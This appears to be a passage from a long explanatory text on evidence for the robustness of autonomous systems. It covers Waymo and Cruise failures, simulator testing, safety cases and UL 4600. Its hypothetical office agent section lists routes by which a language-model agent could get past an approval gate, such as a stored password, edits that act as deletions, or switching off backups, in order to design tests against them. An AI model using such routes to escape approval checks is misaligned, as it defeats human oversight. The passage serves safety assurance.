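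Here the system detected the danger but responded wrongly by continuing. The recall report does not explain why it continued, but one possible reason is that stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, and most water on roads is shallow. Suppose only one in 200 of the patches that a car marks as possibly too deep is actually too deep. Stopping for all of them is then the better policy only if driving into deep water is more than 199 times as bad as a needless stop. That may well be true, but the designers have to make that comparison, even if they improve the water detector. Slowing down gives the car time to gather more information, but it still has to either enter the water or stay out once it gets there.

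On the same day, Waymo changed the intended operating conditions, using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars away from faster roads when and where flooding was more likely. In May, it was still working on a final remedy. The restrictions reduce how often a car has to make the decision, but they depend on predicting where water will be, so they would probably not help if a water main burst on a dry day.

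In November 2026, a storm flooded streets in San Francisco, and several Waymo cars that could not get through caused traffic jams (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). Waymo suspended its service, across the Bay Area according to CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* (2026). The jams show that a car can avoid harm to itself and still hold up the traffic behind it. They don't show that the old fault had returned, because the recall concerned cars that entered water on faster roads.

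### A fallback that relied on faulty perception

In Cruise's October 2023 crash, the fallback of pulling over itself did harm, because the pedestrian was under the car. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that a review by Exponent, an engineering firm, found that the car moved about 20 feet at 7.7 miles per hour. Her feet and lower legs were visible in one of its cameras the whole time, and the software briefly detected her legs but neither classified nor tracked her. The software also had the car's position wrong and did not register that it was already in the lane next to the kerb.

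Cruise says the system chose its response according to who else was involved, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. The manoeuvre therefore depended on several judgements by the same complex software that had just lost track of a person. By Sha's standard, that fallback had no protection from faults in the complex software. A simpler rule, such as staying put after any collision until a person has looked at the camera images, would have needed none of those judgements. But it would also leave cars standing in traffic after minor scrapes, which is presumably why Cruise chose a more complex rule.

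Live evidence about a fallback is hard to collect because a good system rarely needs it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the summary that closed the inquiry, covers 2,759 reports about how Cruise's cars behaved around pedestrians and after collisions. Only five involved a Cruise car hitting a pedestrian. Even if the response had worked in all five, a failure rate of 45% would have been compatible with that record. Cruise's fleet could drive for years without producing much evidence about what its cars did in the seconds after hitting someone. That evidence had to come mostly from scenario tests, which would cover a person lying under the car only if someone thought to include that case.

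### The San Francisco power cut

A fallback that works well for one car can also fail when a thousand cars need it at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the answer before crossing. Waymo's account of the event, *Autonomously navigating the real world*, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

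For the first few hours, the cars had little trouble with dark traffic signals. In a filing with the state commission that regulates robotaxi services, Waymo (2026) reported that the cars' requests for confirmation began to rise far above their usual number at about 5 p.m. Answers took longer, and some cars stood waiting at intersections. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 p.m.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more in which they could not proceed without outside help. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Not all the stops happened at dark signals, and some were due to ordinary congestion, so dividing them by the number of crossings would not give a failure rate.

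Such a system can quickly run out of people to answer requests, as an example with invented request rates shows. If 1,000 cars each ask for help once an hour and each answer takes 30 seconds, about 8 people are needed to keep up. If each car asks 20 times an hour, about 167 are needed.

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that in February 2026 about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of 3,000 cars. If all 70 served the 1,000 cars in the example, they could answer 140 requests a minute. That would be enough if each car asked eight times an hour, but not if each asked 20 times. At 20 requests an hour, each car would get an answer only about every seven minutes. It would drive for two and a half minutes before having to ask again, then stand still for about four and a half minutes. About 650 of the 1,000 cars would be stationary at any moment.

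In this example, each car recognises the dark signal, responds with suitable caution and requests help, just as it did in its tests. On a normal day, a few assistants are enough because different cars need help at different times. A power cut gives all the cars the same problem at once. A test with one car at one dark signal would not show the resulting backlog of requests, and neither would 7,000 such tests, unless they ran at the same time and shared the same assistants.

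The backlog also affected people who had nothing to do with Waymo. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late because a stationary Waymo car had blocked its way. Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a fire. Waymo's second line of help, a hotline for first responders, was overloaded too. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, most of it on hold.

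The agency identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. It thinks the true number was higher, because staff had more urgent work than writing reports. At least one incident did not come from the backlog, since a Waymo car was already in the way when firefighters reached the burning substation at 2:20 p.m., well before the requests surged. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Suspending the service is also a fallback, and taking hundreds of cars off the road takes time, especially when the streets are already jammed.

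### Waymo's changes and its critics

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when its fleet was small, and that they had worked in smaller outages. By the end of January, it had set up an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals and a way to mark a region as having an outage. In March, the company said it could now tell the whole fleet about an outage, so that cars at dark signals would not need to ask for confirmation (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, adds that Waymo had given its hotline staff more training and begun to sort problems by urgency.

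The message to the fleet is a good fix for this failure because it removes the requests instead of answering them faster. It also removes a check, which is reasonable given that the cars had crossed thousands of dark signals successfully. But the fix works only if someone recognises a regional blackout and the cars can receive the message. It does little for other causes of simultaneous requests, such as smoke, a mass evacuation or a badly drawn map.

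Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless-car safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. He thought Waymo should have suspended the service as soon as the cars began having trouble. At a city hearing in March, Waymo's representatives said they had wanted passengers to reach their destinations, and they apologised for poor communication with the city, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Koopman worries more about an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), he argues that regulators should demand proof that Waymo's cars would handle one properly.

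An earthquake could also take down the mobile network, and the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith points out in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the cars could then not ask for help. He objects to counting a stop in an active traffic lane as a safe fallback. A car at level 4 of driving automation is supposed to reach a safe state without human help, so in his view one that pauses in traffic until someone answers arguably belongs at level 3. He also noticed that some of the stranded cars were blocking each other. Helping them in the order they asked might achieve nothing, because the car at the front of the jam has to move first.

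More assistants would shorten the queue, and San Francisco officials have asked for them. But assistants also make mistakes, as one did when asked about a school bus. Senator Markey's office says a federal investigation casts doubt on companies' claims that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Critics also want more information. Waymo at first treated the number of stops as confidential. Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026) reports that when the company appeared before the state commission in January, its representative spoke of a "small number of instances" in which cars had obstructed emergency vehicles. Waymo published the total number of stops three weeks later, but at the March hearing it still declined to say how long disabled cars had blocked traffic. Without the length and location of the stops, outsiders can't tell how much of the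 disruption came from the backlog and how much from the power cut.

The weakness was known before the power cut, although Waymo called the event a novel challenge and its size may have been new to the company. On June 8, 2025, during an earlier city emergency, dispatchers called the hotline five times without getting effective help, until the mayor sent a text message. Smith and his fellow legal scholar Matthew Wansley had also already urged companies to plan for overwhelmed remote assistants. In July 2026, after stalled Waymo cars had contributed to gridlock during the Fourth of July celebrations, the mayor asked California for statewide standards for major events and emergencies, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026).

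San Francisco's agencies want companies to test their emergency plans in joint exercises. An October 2025 paper co-written by Wansley and quoted by Smart Cities Dive proposed that regulators require simulated emergencies. Such a drill could expose a problem without predicting the disaster that would cause it. If 1,000 simulated cars had all requested help within a few minutes, the queue would have formed whether the scenario involved a substation fire, an earthquake or no specified cause.

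## What counts as evidence of robustness?

Robustness means behaving acceptably across a stated range of changes, so the value of any evidence depends on which changes it covers. For example, a drill with 1,000 simulated cars could show whether Waymo's assistants can cope with a surge of requests, but not how often surges happen or what the cars would do if the mobile network failed at the same time.

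Suppose a company wants a language-model agent to handle its email, files and supplier payments. The developers claim that the agent never makes an irreversible change without a person's approval. A model proposes actions, and a separate program, the gate, holds every action on a list of irreversible ones until someone approves it. The developers could support their claim in several ways:

| Evidence | What it can show | How it can mislead |
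|---|---|---|
| Repeated scenario tests | The agent asks for approval in the situations the developers staged | The developers may have adjusted the agent until it passed |
| Scenarios that outsiders write and withhold | Its success does not depend on the developers knowing the test | Outsiders can overlook the same things, and each use reveals more of the test |
| Searches for failure | A particular weakness exists | The number of failures found says little about how often users would meet them |
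| Injected faults | The agent stays safe when a chosen part breaks | Engineers inject only the faults they think of, often one at a time |
| Formal proof | Nothing gets past the gate in a mathematical model of the system | The real system may differ from the model |
| Silent running | What the agent would do with real requests | Its proposals have no consequences |
| Gradual release | How it behaves with real users and real consequences | Early users may be unusual, and some problems appear only at scale |

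In silent running, the agent only records what it would do, while staff handle the requests as before. If it proposes deleting a folder, the folder stays, and the agent makes its next proposal with the folder still there. Driving researchers have the same problem with recorded journeys because, as Lambertenghi and colleagues point out, a fixed recording can't capture how a car's actions change what it observes next. Silent running also can't show whether staff would read 200 approval requests a day or approve them without reading.

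A gradual release would show whether people read confirmation requests carefully, but possibly too late. Ten volunteers in the first month might read every request carefully, and the problem might appear only once 1,000 employees with deadlines are using the system. Waymo's confirmation requests likewise became a problem only at scale.

Injecting faults directly tests a fallback that might otherwise go unused for years. An engineer could disconnect the approval service and check that the gate still holds the action. But the gate might pass that test and a separate test with a wrong clock, yet still accept an expired approval when both faults occur together.

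A proof can cover every combination of events in its model, which no set of tests can do. But the hospital robot's braking proof didn't apply on a wet floor, because the model it relied on had only dry floors. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, adds that verified components can fail when combined if their assumptions conflict. For example, engineers might prove that the gate releases a payment only after approval, and that the payment service completes every released payment by retrying if the bank doesn't answer. If the bank received the first attempt but its reply was lost, the company pays twice on one approval.

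Withheld tests matter most when the claim is about how good a system is, and less when it is about which of two systems is better. Koyejo notes in *Compass and certificate* that classifiers scored 11 to 14 percentage points lower on a remake of the ImageNet test than on the original, but kept almost the same ranking. The claim that an agent never acts without approval is of the first kind, so showing that it ranks above other agents would not be enough.

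*AI Sandboxes* (Singh, Mahmoud and Murillo, 2026) proposes that a claim about live use should be no stronger than its weakest necessary evidence. In its hypothetical example, a robot passes a large set of simulated tests and then makes unsafe contact with a real object, because the simulator had an idealised gripper and perfect timing. More simulated tests would not have helped. Similarly, a million successful tests of the gate can't make up for missing evidence that its list of irreversible actions is complete. The rule applies only to evidence the claim needs, because two independent arguments for the same point can compensate for each other's weaknesses.

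### Searching for failures

A search algorithm typically starts with random scenarios, keeps those that came closest to failure, and combines and alters them to make the next batch. *SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) used such a search to test how a driving program called Autoware Mini brakes for pedestrians. The search varied the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed and the distance at which the pedestrian started to cross. On average, about 60% of the scenarios it tried were failures, in which the moving car came too close to the pedestrian. The search is designed to spend most of its time on scenarios where the car does badly, so this doesn't mean that the car would fail at 60% of real crossings.

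Counting failures is no better a guide to risk than counting hazardous scenarios. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM software systems in which more than 60% of the faults would each cause a failure about once in 5,000 years of operation.

Zhao and colleagues show that neither staged tests nor random samples of real operation are always better at finding faults. Suppose a car mishandles one in ten encounters with horse riders, and the testers can run 1,000 scenarios. If they divide driving into 100 types of scenario and run ten of each, they have a 65% chance of discovering the fault. If riders appear in only one real scenario in 10,000, a random sample of 1,000 has a 1% chance of revealing it. But if the car instead mishandles one in ten parked vans, which appear in a fifth of real scenarios, the random sample is almost certain to reveal the fault, while ten staged tests still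 have a 65% chance.

A search for faults that finds none is hard to interpret unless the testers know how good the search is. They can estimate this by planting known faults and counting how many it finds, although planted faults may be easier to find than natural ones.

### When simulators disagree

Most searches for failures run in simulation, so their results depend partly on the simulator. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) ran the same lane-keeping program on the same 70-metre road with three bends in three simulators. The car stayed in its lane in Udacity but left it in Donkey and BeamNG. Differences in simulated physics, timing problems and software bugs can all cause such disagreements. When the researchers searched for failures in a single simulator, on average only 47% of the failures they found also occurred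 in other simulators.

The *SimFusion* experiments included a larger comparison, between fast, simple simulators and slow, detailed ones. The driving program Autoware Mini receives the exact positions of nearby objects in the simple simulator, but has to work them out from simulated laser readings in the detailed one. The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both kinds of simulator, and the verdicts agreed in 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for a second program, FrenetiX.

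Those percentages overstate how interchangeable the simulators are, because nearly all the matching results were passes. Only 1.7% of the scenarios produced a failure in both simulators, so of the scenarios that produced a failure in at least one, fewer than 8% did so in both. In a test where another vehicle cuts in front of the car, searches that used only the simple simulator ran about 610 scenarios each and found no failures that also occurred in the detailed simulator. Searches in the detailed simulator ran about half as many scenarios and found an average of 129 failures each.

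Finding the same failure in several simulators helps to rule out a quirk of one of them. But simulators can share mistakes, and Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that even when simulators agree, their results may not match what happens on the road. Their October 2026 review of 235 studies also shows that researchers rarely measure whether the verdict would be the same in reality, which is what a tester most needs to know. Of these studies, 107 compared sensor readings or what the car perceived, and 96 compared how it drove. Only 34 measured safety outcomes such as collisions, and only eight reported how often the car passed or failed or a driver had to take over.

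The review recommends running matched tests in simulation and in reality, and reporting false confidence separately from false alarms, because a single agreement rate combines the two.

Zhao and colleagues use invented numbers to illustrate one way to check a simulator. A car has 17 near misses in 500 road scenarios (3.4%) and 45 in 2,000 simulated ones (2.25%). The testers want 95% confidence that the two estimates differ by less than two percentage points, but these results give only 83%. They improve the simulator, which then produces 58 near misses in 2,000 scenarios (2.9%) and passes the check. A further 50,000 simulated scenarios put the simulated rate between 2.7% and 3.0%.

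That narrow range applies only to the simulator. The 500 road scenarios are still compatible with a real rate between about 2% and 5%, and only more driving or independent reasons to trust the simulator can narrow the real-world estimate. The simulator might also produce the right number of near misses in the wrong situations. And if the failures that matter are rare, 500 road scenarios will probably contain none, so a simulator that never produces them will pass the check.

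### Which part produced the result?

Suppose the office agent completes 3,000 test tasks without an unapproved irreversible change. The developers credit the gate, but the model may simply never have tried anything that the gate had to stop. To find out, they can remove the gate, swap the model and vary the kind of task. The following invented results show the number of unapproved irreversible changes in 1,000 tasks of each kind:

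| | Managing files | Paying suppliers | Sending email |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A with the gate | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Model A without the gate | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Model B with the gate | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Model B without the gate | 45 | 20 | 30 |

Removing the gate makes little difference with Model A, so the original result came mostly from the model's own caution. The gate does work for files and payments, where it stops Model B's mistakes, but it does nothing for email because someone forgot to put sending a message on the list. Model A always asked first, so the original test didn't reveal the omission. If the company had relied on those 3,000 tasks, the fault would have appeared when it switched to another model. If the developers had tested only files, they would have missed the fault even after swapping models.

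*From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) recommends keeping the model, the software around it and the environment separate when interpreting any result, because changing the software alone can alter the score, as it did for GPT-5.4. The paper also cites comparisons suggesting that teams of agents sometimes do better than a single agent because they use more computing. A fair test of removing part of a system must therefore give the reduced system the same time and computing budget as the full one.

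*SimFusion* uses a learned program to predict whether a simple and a detailed simulator will agree on each scenario, and runs the detailed one if they might not. To test whether the program helps, the study replaced it with a random choice and left everything else unchanged. For FrenetiX, the learned program found 22% more failures than the random choice did, so it does help.

The paper's results suggest that most of the gain came from mixing two simulators, although the paper credits the learned program that chooses between them. Searches for FrenetiX failures found an average of 44 with the learned program and 16 with the detailed simulator alone. The 22% difference between learned and random choice implies that a random choice would find about 36. Mixing the simulators therefore accounts for about 20 of the 28 extra failures, and the learned choice for about eight.

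Removing one part at a time can also make a useful part look useless. If the model and the gate would each prevent the same deletion, removing only one changes nothing. The developers have to remove both, preferably in a copy of the office's systems, to see what the two were preventing.

### How companies decide that they have tested enough

For *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), Song, Gao and colleagues interviewed nine people who develop and test automated driving systems, each at a different company. The interviewees worked in Sweden, China, Germany, Britain, Japan and Belgium, and included testers, engineers, a researcher and a managing director. Each interview lasted about an hour.

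None of the companies had a single threshold for deciding that a system was ready. One interviewee's team compared results with requirements set before testing. Others looked at how many kinds of scenario they had covered, or relied on engineers' experience when the numbers were inconclusive. Two looked for saturation, the point at which further driving produces no more unexpected behaviour, and one of those described releasing the system in stages, with a mileage target for each. Time and money also limited how much testing some of them did.

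Saturation is a sensible reason to stop looking for common problems. It is much weaker evidence about rare ones, because a long run without surprises is statistically no stronger than any other record without failures. The interviewee most sceptical of saturation said it was hard to know how much road data would show that a system was mature.

Another interviewee treated certification scenarios as a minimum and comparison with human drivers as a higher standard. Companies that fail a certification test may repeat it. A later pass is then harder to interpret, because the developers may have fixed the general problem or only the case the examiners used.

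Song and colleagues identified 13 difficulties in all. Interviewees had partial remedies for several, such as adding scenarios from road data when their test scenarios proved too narrow. They had no general solution for failures that can't be reproduced, or for deciding what counts as "safe enough". One interviewee also reported that models can behave differently after engineers compress them to run on a car's computer, so test results for the original model may not apply to the compressed one.

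Nine interviews are too few to show how common any practice is, and the researchers found seven of the nine interviewees through their own contacts. They also relied on what the interviewees told them and did not inspect test records. The study is better evidence that experienced teams find the decision difficult than it is of how the whole industry makes it.

### A safety case for the office agent

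A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. It puts in writing reasoning that would otherwise stay in engineers' heads. The standard UL 4600 requires one for vehicles and other products that operate without human supervision, and UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) announced the standard's extension to self-driving trucks. According to the standard's scope section, reproduced in the GlobalSpec standards catalogue, its requirements are "necessary, but possibly not sufficient", so meeting them does not prove that a product is safe.

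The same method can be applied to the office agent. Its developers first have to make the claim precise: in the accounts department, with the present software, the agent makes no irreversible change unless an authorised person has seen and approved that change. They then divide it into smaller claims that people can check:

| Claim | Evidence | Assumption | Observation that would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
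| The gate's list includes every irreversible action | Administrators try to undo each unlisted action in a copy of the systems | Suppliers of the office software don't change how its commands work | Staff can't undo an unlisted action |
| No listed action gets past the gate | A proof of the gate's logic, injected faults, and tests with a model told to get round it | The agent has no other route, such as a stored password | A service's own records show a listed action without an approval |
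| Approvers understand what they approve | Trials in which some requests contain planted errors | Staff have as much time as they had in the trials | Staff approve a planted error during a routine check |
| The agent changes only what the person approved | Tests in which a file changes between approval and action | Every service reports exactly what it changed | The changed items differ from the approved ones |

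The records in the last column should come from the file and payment services, because the agent's own account might be wrong. Zhu and Cai likewise recommend that checks compare what actually changed with what the person wanted.

The developers then look for defeaters, which are reasons the argument might fail even if all the evidence is correct. The agent might erase a document's contents by editing it, and editing is not on the list. It might move a file to a recycling bin that empties itself after 30 days, so the move becomes irreversible if nobody notices in time. Two actions that are harmless separately, such as switching off backups and overwriting a file, might do permanent damage together.

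Each defeater needs an answer. The developers could keep old versions of every document for a year, which answers the first two defeaters but not the third if the agent can also switch off that storage. They could also add the backup settings to the gate's list, or narrow the claim to exclude the services involved. If a defeater remains unanswered, it stays in the safety case as an open doubt, and whoever approves the release has to decide whether to accept it.

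UL 4600 also requires developers to keep checking the argument in live use, with safety performance indicators. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) defines an indicator as a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim. If the measurement crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developers have to revise their argument. For example, the number of approvals per day becomes an indicator once the developers claim that staff have time to read each request and set a limit of 40 requests per person per day.

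The main claim allows no unapproved irreversible changes, so a single one refutes it. One incident may not be enough to refute a claim about a rate. If a car's safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, an early incident may be the one allowed, so the company has to look at the whole fleet's record before drawing a conclusion.

Counting lost files reveals a problem only after the damage is done. UL 4600 therefore requires leading indicators, which signal a problem beforehand, in addition to lagging ones like this count. For the agent, a leading indicator might be the share of payment requests that staff approve within two seconds, since nobody can read a request that quickly.

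Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024), in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*, looked for defeaters in the indicators themselves. A claim can be false while all its indicators look normal, a warning can come too late for anyone to respond, and no set of indicators may be enough for a complex system in a changing world. They suggest monitoring how well the indicators work. If the office loses a file without a warning from any leading indicator, the developers need to replace the file and also find out which indicator was missing. This improves the safety case after each surprise but doesn't prevent the first one.

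### Does a safety case encourage confirmation bias?

Nancy Leveson, who stresses that accidents can happen even when every component works as designed, has long objected to safety cases. She says people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. The office agent's developers, for instance, could fill in the evidence column of their table with the first successful tests they find and consider the job done. Leveson would rather have engineers look for ways a system could cause harm and design against them.

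The best-known example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft. In 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Its safety case, completed the year before, had missed serious fire hazards. An official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared the safety case had widely assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway, because it had flown for more than 30 years.

Supporters of safety cases reply that confirmation bias affects every kind of assessment, and that a written argument at least gives critics specific claims to challenge. For example, a safety case would include the assumption that the agent has no stored password, which a certificate marked only "passed" omits, so a sceptical administrator could check it. The Nimrod review itself recommended keeping safety cases, but shortening them and renaming them "risk cases".

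Another reply is that defeaters require engineers to do the search that Leveson wants. This is persuasive only if someone other than the developers looks for the defeaters, because developers who want to release the agent can easily list objections they already know how to answer. Both sides argue mainly from accidents and engineering experience, since hardly anyone has compared similar projects with and without safety cases.

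To reduce the bias, the company could pay an outside team for each irreversible change the team gets past the gate. It could also let that team write the list of refuting observations before the tests begin, and require the team's agreement before anyone removes an item.

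## Do repairs made after live failures hold?

When live use refutes a claim in a safety case, the developers have to revise their argument. Usually they also have to change the system and then find out whether the change worked. On November 6, 2026, Waymo updated its software to reduce its cars' exposure to closed freeway lanes. Three days later, three of its cars drove into closed freeway lanes.

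### The repair cycle

Suppose the hospital robot has driven into the water from the burst pipe. Its engineers first have to notice the failure, which may take a while if the log records only a late delivery. They then work out what happened from the scanner readings, the camera images and what the porters saw.

Next, they find where in the architecture the fault lies, which may be far from where the trouble appeared. Better tyres would be a poor repair for the slipping wheels, because the declared conditions required a dry floor and the robot had no way to check for one. Its scanner couldn't detect water, and its runtime monitor relied on the scanner.

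While the engineers work on a repair, they keep the robots off the ground floor. This restriction takes effect at once and requires knowing only where the failure happens, not why.

They decide to add a moisture sensor near the wheels. Before release, they test it in conditions they didn't use when designing it, such as soapy water, a spilled milkshake and a floor damp from mopping. They fit it to two of the twenty robots, watch those two for a month, and fit the rest if nothing goes wrong. They have to watch for new failures as well as the old one, since a robot that stops at every damp floor would be little use to a hospital.

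### How much evidence a repair needs

The engineers will certainly rerun the flood. If the robot now stops at the water's edge, the repair works as intended. But they would have kept adjusting the robot until it passed, so the result is weak evidence about other wet floors. Any failure that engineers turn into a test stops being independent evidence in this way, but the test is still worth running on every new version of the software because it can reveal that the old fault has come back.

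Engineers can keep some evidence independent by holding back part of the failure log. If the log contains 20 similar failures, they can design the repair with 12 and save eight for testing. If the repaired robot handles all eight, they can be 95% confident that it fails in at most about 31% of such cases. That is a modest result, but rerunning the other 12 would add almost nothing. If the robot fails one of the eight and the engineers use that case to improve the repair, they need new cases for the next check.

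Live use can provide stronger evidence. If a repaired system runs without failure through as much use as would previously have produced about three failures, the 3/n rule gives 95% confidence that its failure rate has fallen. A robot that used to get stuck three times a month would need to run for one month without getting stuck.

The clean month shows only that the fault has become less frequent, not that it is gone. Showing that the rate has fallen to less than a tenth of what it was would take ten clean months. For rare faults, even showing that the rate has fallen may not be feasible. Confirming a repair would take 30 million to 300 million clean miles, based on Cruise's estimate of how often a collision like its 2023 crash could recur. Waymo's present fleet would take between seven weeks and a year and a half to drive that far.

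The old rate is also easy to overestimate, because companies tend to make repairs after a bad run. If the robots get stuck three times a month on average, and the engineers make a repair after a month with eight cases, they should expect about three the next month even if the repair does nothing. Comparing those two months would make a useless repair look effective.

A robot restricted from the ground floor can't build up a clean record there. The engineers can learn something from staged floods and silent running, but eventually they have to let the repaired robot back among patients. A gradual release limits how many people are exposed if the repair fails.

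### A rule that overrode stopping for school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began stopping for such buses and then driving past them.

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with NHTSA, attributes the failures to a change in how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. The change came in a software release dated August 20, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars already had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, which include public buses and school buses. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then drove on to clear the way while the bus's lights were still flashing.

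The older rule had not caused this problem before. The danger depended on what the rule did with the new method's predictions, so testing the method alone could have shown an improvement, and testing the rule with the old predictions would also have missed the problem.

Waymo went through the early steps of the cycle quickly. Its monitoring detected the first known case on September 22, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed a bus. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. That month NHTSA opened an inquiry into a case in Atlanta. Because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week, the agency judged that there had probably been others.

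On October 30, a Waymo safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. After what Waymo describes as successful validation, the company installed it on all affected vehicles between November 5 and November 17. The new software no longer prioritizes clearing the way over staying stopped for a school bus with its signals on. In December, Waymo filed a recall of 3,067 driving systems, all of which already had the repair.

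In a letter of November 20, 2025, the Austin school district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. (*Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code*). Four days later, an NHTSA official asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo declined to suspend service and said its recent fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

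The district had counted 19 violations since the start of the school year, an average of 1.5 a week. In one, a student had just crossed in front of a car and was still in the road when the car passed the bus. Five of the 19 came after November 5, when Waymo wrote to the district that software updates were in place to solve the problem.

Some of the cars in those five violations may have been running the old software, because Waymo was still installing the repair until November 17. That makes the violations weaker evidence against the repair. The fault also may not account for all the earlier violations. Waymo tied 12 citations to it, the last on November 14. Even if all 12 were in Austin, that leaves seven of the district's 19 violations, each of which either had another cause or did not lead to a citation that Waymo linked to the fault.

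By mid-January 2026, the district had counted 24 violations, five more than about eight weeks earlier, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. If three of those weeks were holidays, the old rate would have produced seven or eight new violations. Even without any improvement, there would be about a 24% chance of five or fewer, so the count does not show that the November repair made Austin's children safer.

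### The remote assistant's answer

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the NTSB, the federal accident investigator, describes what followed.

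Three human drivers passed a school bus that had its stop arms out. A Waymo car sent a question to a remote assistant in Novi, Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth human driver passed before the assistant answered "No". The Waymo car then drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out, and the driver behind the car followed. Nobody was hurt.

This failure had a different cause from the one Waymo named in its recall. In the autumn, the cars' software wrongly determined that they were in the way. In January, the car stopped, could not identify the scene with confidence, requested help from a person and received a wrong answer. The November repair changed what a car does once it has identified a school bus with its signals on, so it could hardly help when a person had just told the car otherwise.

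In both failures, though, the car had stopped correctly or was about to, and something else was able to override the stop. Waymo had changed one rule so that it could no longer do this, but the assistant still could. A broader repair would start by listing everything that can release a car from a stop for a school bus. Waymo could then require, for instance, that two assistants agree, or that the car wait a few minutes whatever the answer. Cars would lose time behind parked buses, but a wrong answer would no longer be enough to send a car past a line of children.

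Another recall suggests the list would be worth making for other kinds of stop too. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that Waymo recalled its software in November 2026 after a collision in which a car had followed a police officer's directions until something briefly hid the officer. A passing lorry can also briefly hide a stop arm, so an engineer testing variations on the school-bus failure might try that, even though it played no part in the original fault.

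Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers. Waymo's safety board considered how often people pass school buses illegally before it decided on the December recall. Comparing Waymo's cars with human drivers helps show how much danger the cars add to ordinary traffic, but not whether the repair worked.

### Most incidents came after the repair

On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's repair was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the school-bus incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the repair. NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the incidents after the repair.

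Most of the Waymo school bus incidents NHTSA counted came after the software fix, but that alone doesn't show that the fix failed, because the period after it was much longer than the period before. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks, and roughly 36 school weeks passed between its replacement and the new inquiry. If 40% of the incidents fell in the nine weeks and 60% in the 36, the weekly rate dropped by more than 60%, and the rate per mile dropped further because the fleet had grown. If 90% came after the fix, the weekly rate more than doubled. The actual counts would settle the question, but NHTSA lists Waymo's count and the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026).

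Waymo replies that it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. If that is right, its cars went about 20 school weeks without a citation. At Austin's old rate of 1.5 violations a week, they would have committed about 30 in that city alone over that time. By the rule for clean records, having no violations in that period would show that the rate had fallen to less than a tenth of what it was.

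Violations may still occur in a period without citations, since someone has to notice each one and write the ticket. The first known case, in September 2025, did not lead to a citation. A clean record from March onwards would also be stronger evidence about the software and the assistants' instructions in March than about the repair made the previous November.

Waymo may well have fixed the fault behind its recall, since nobody has publicly tied a later incident to it. But its cars kept passing school buses for at least two months, in at least one case for a different reason, so the repair did not solve the problem for parents in Austin. Bot Mutiny reports that the NTSB was still investigating in November, and the agency's final account may show how many causes there were.

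### Closed freeway lanes

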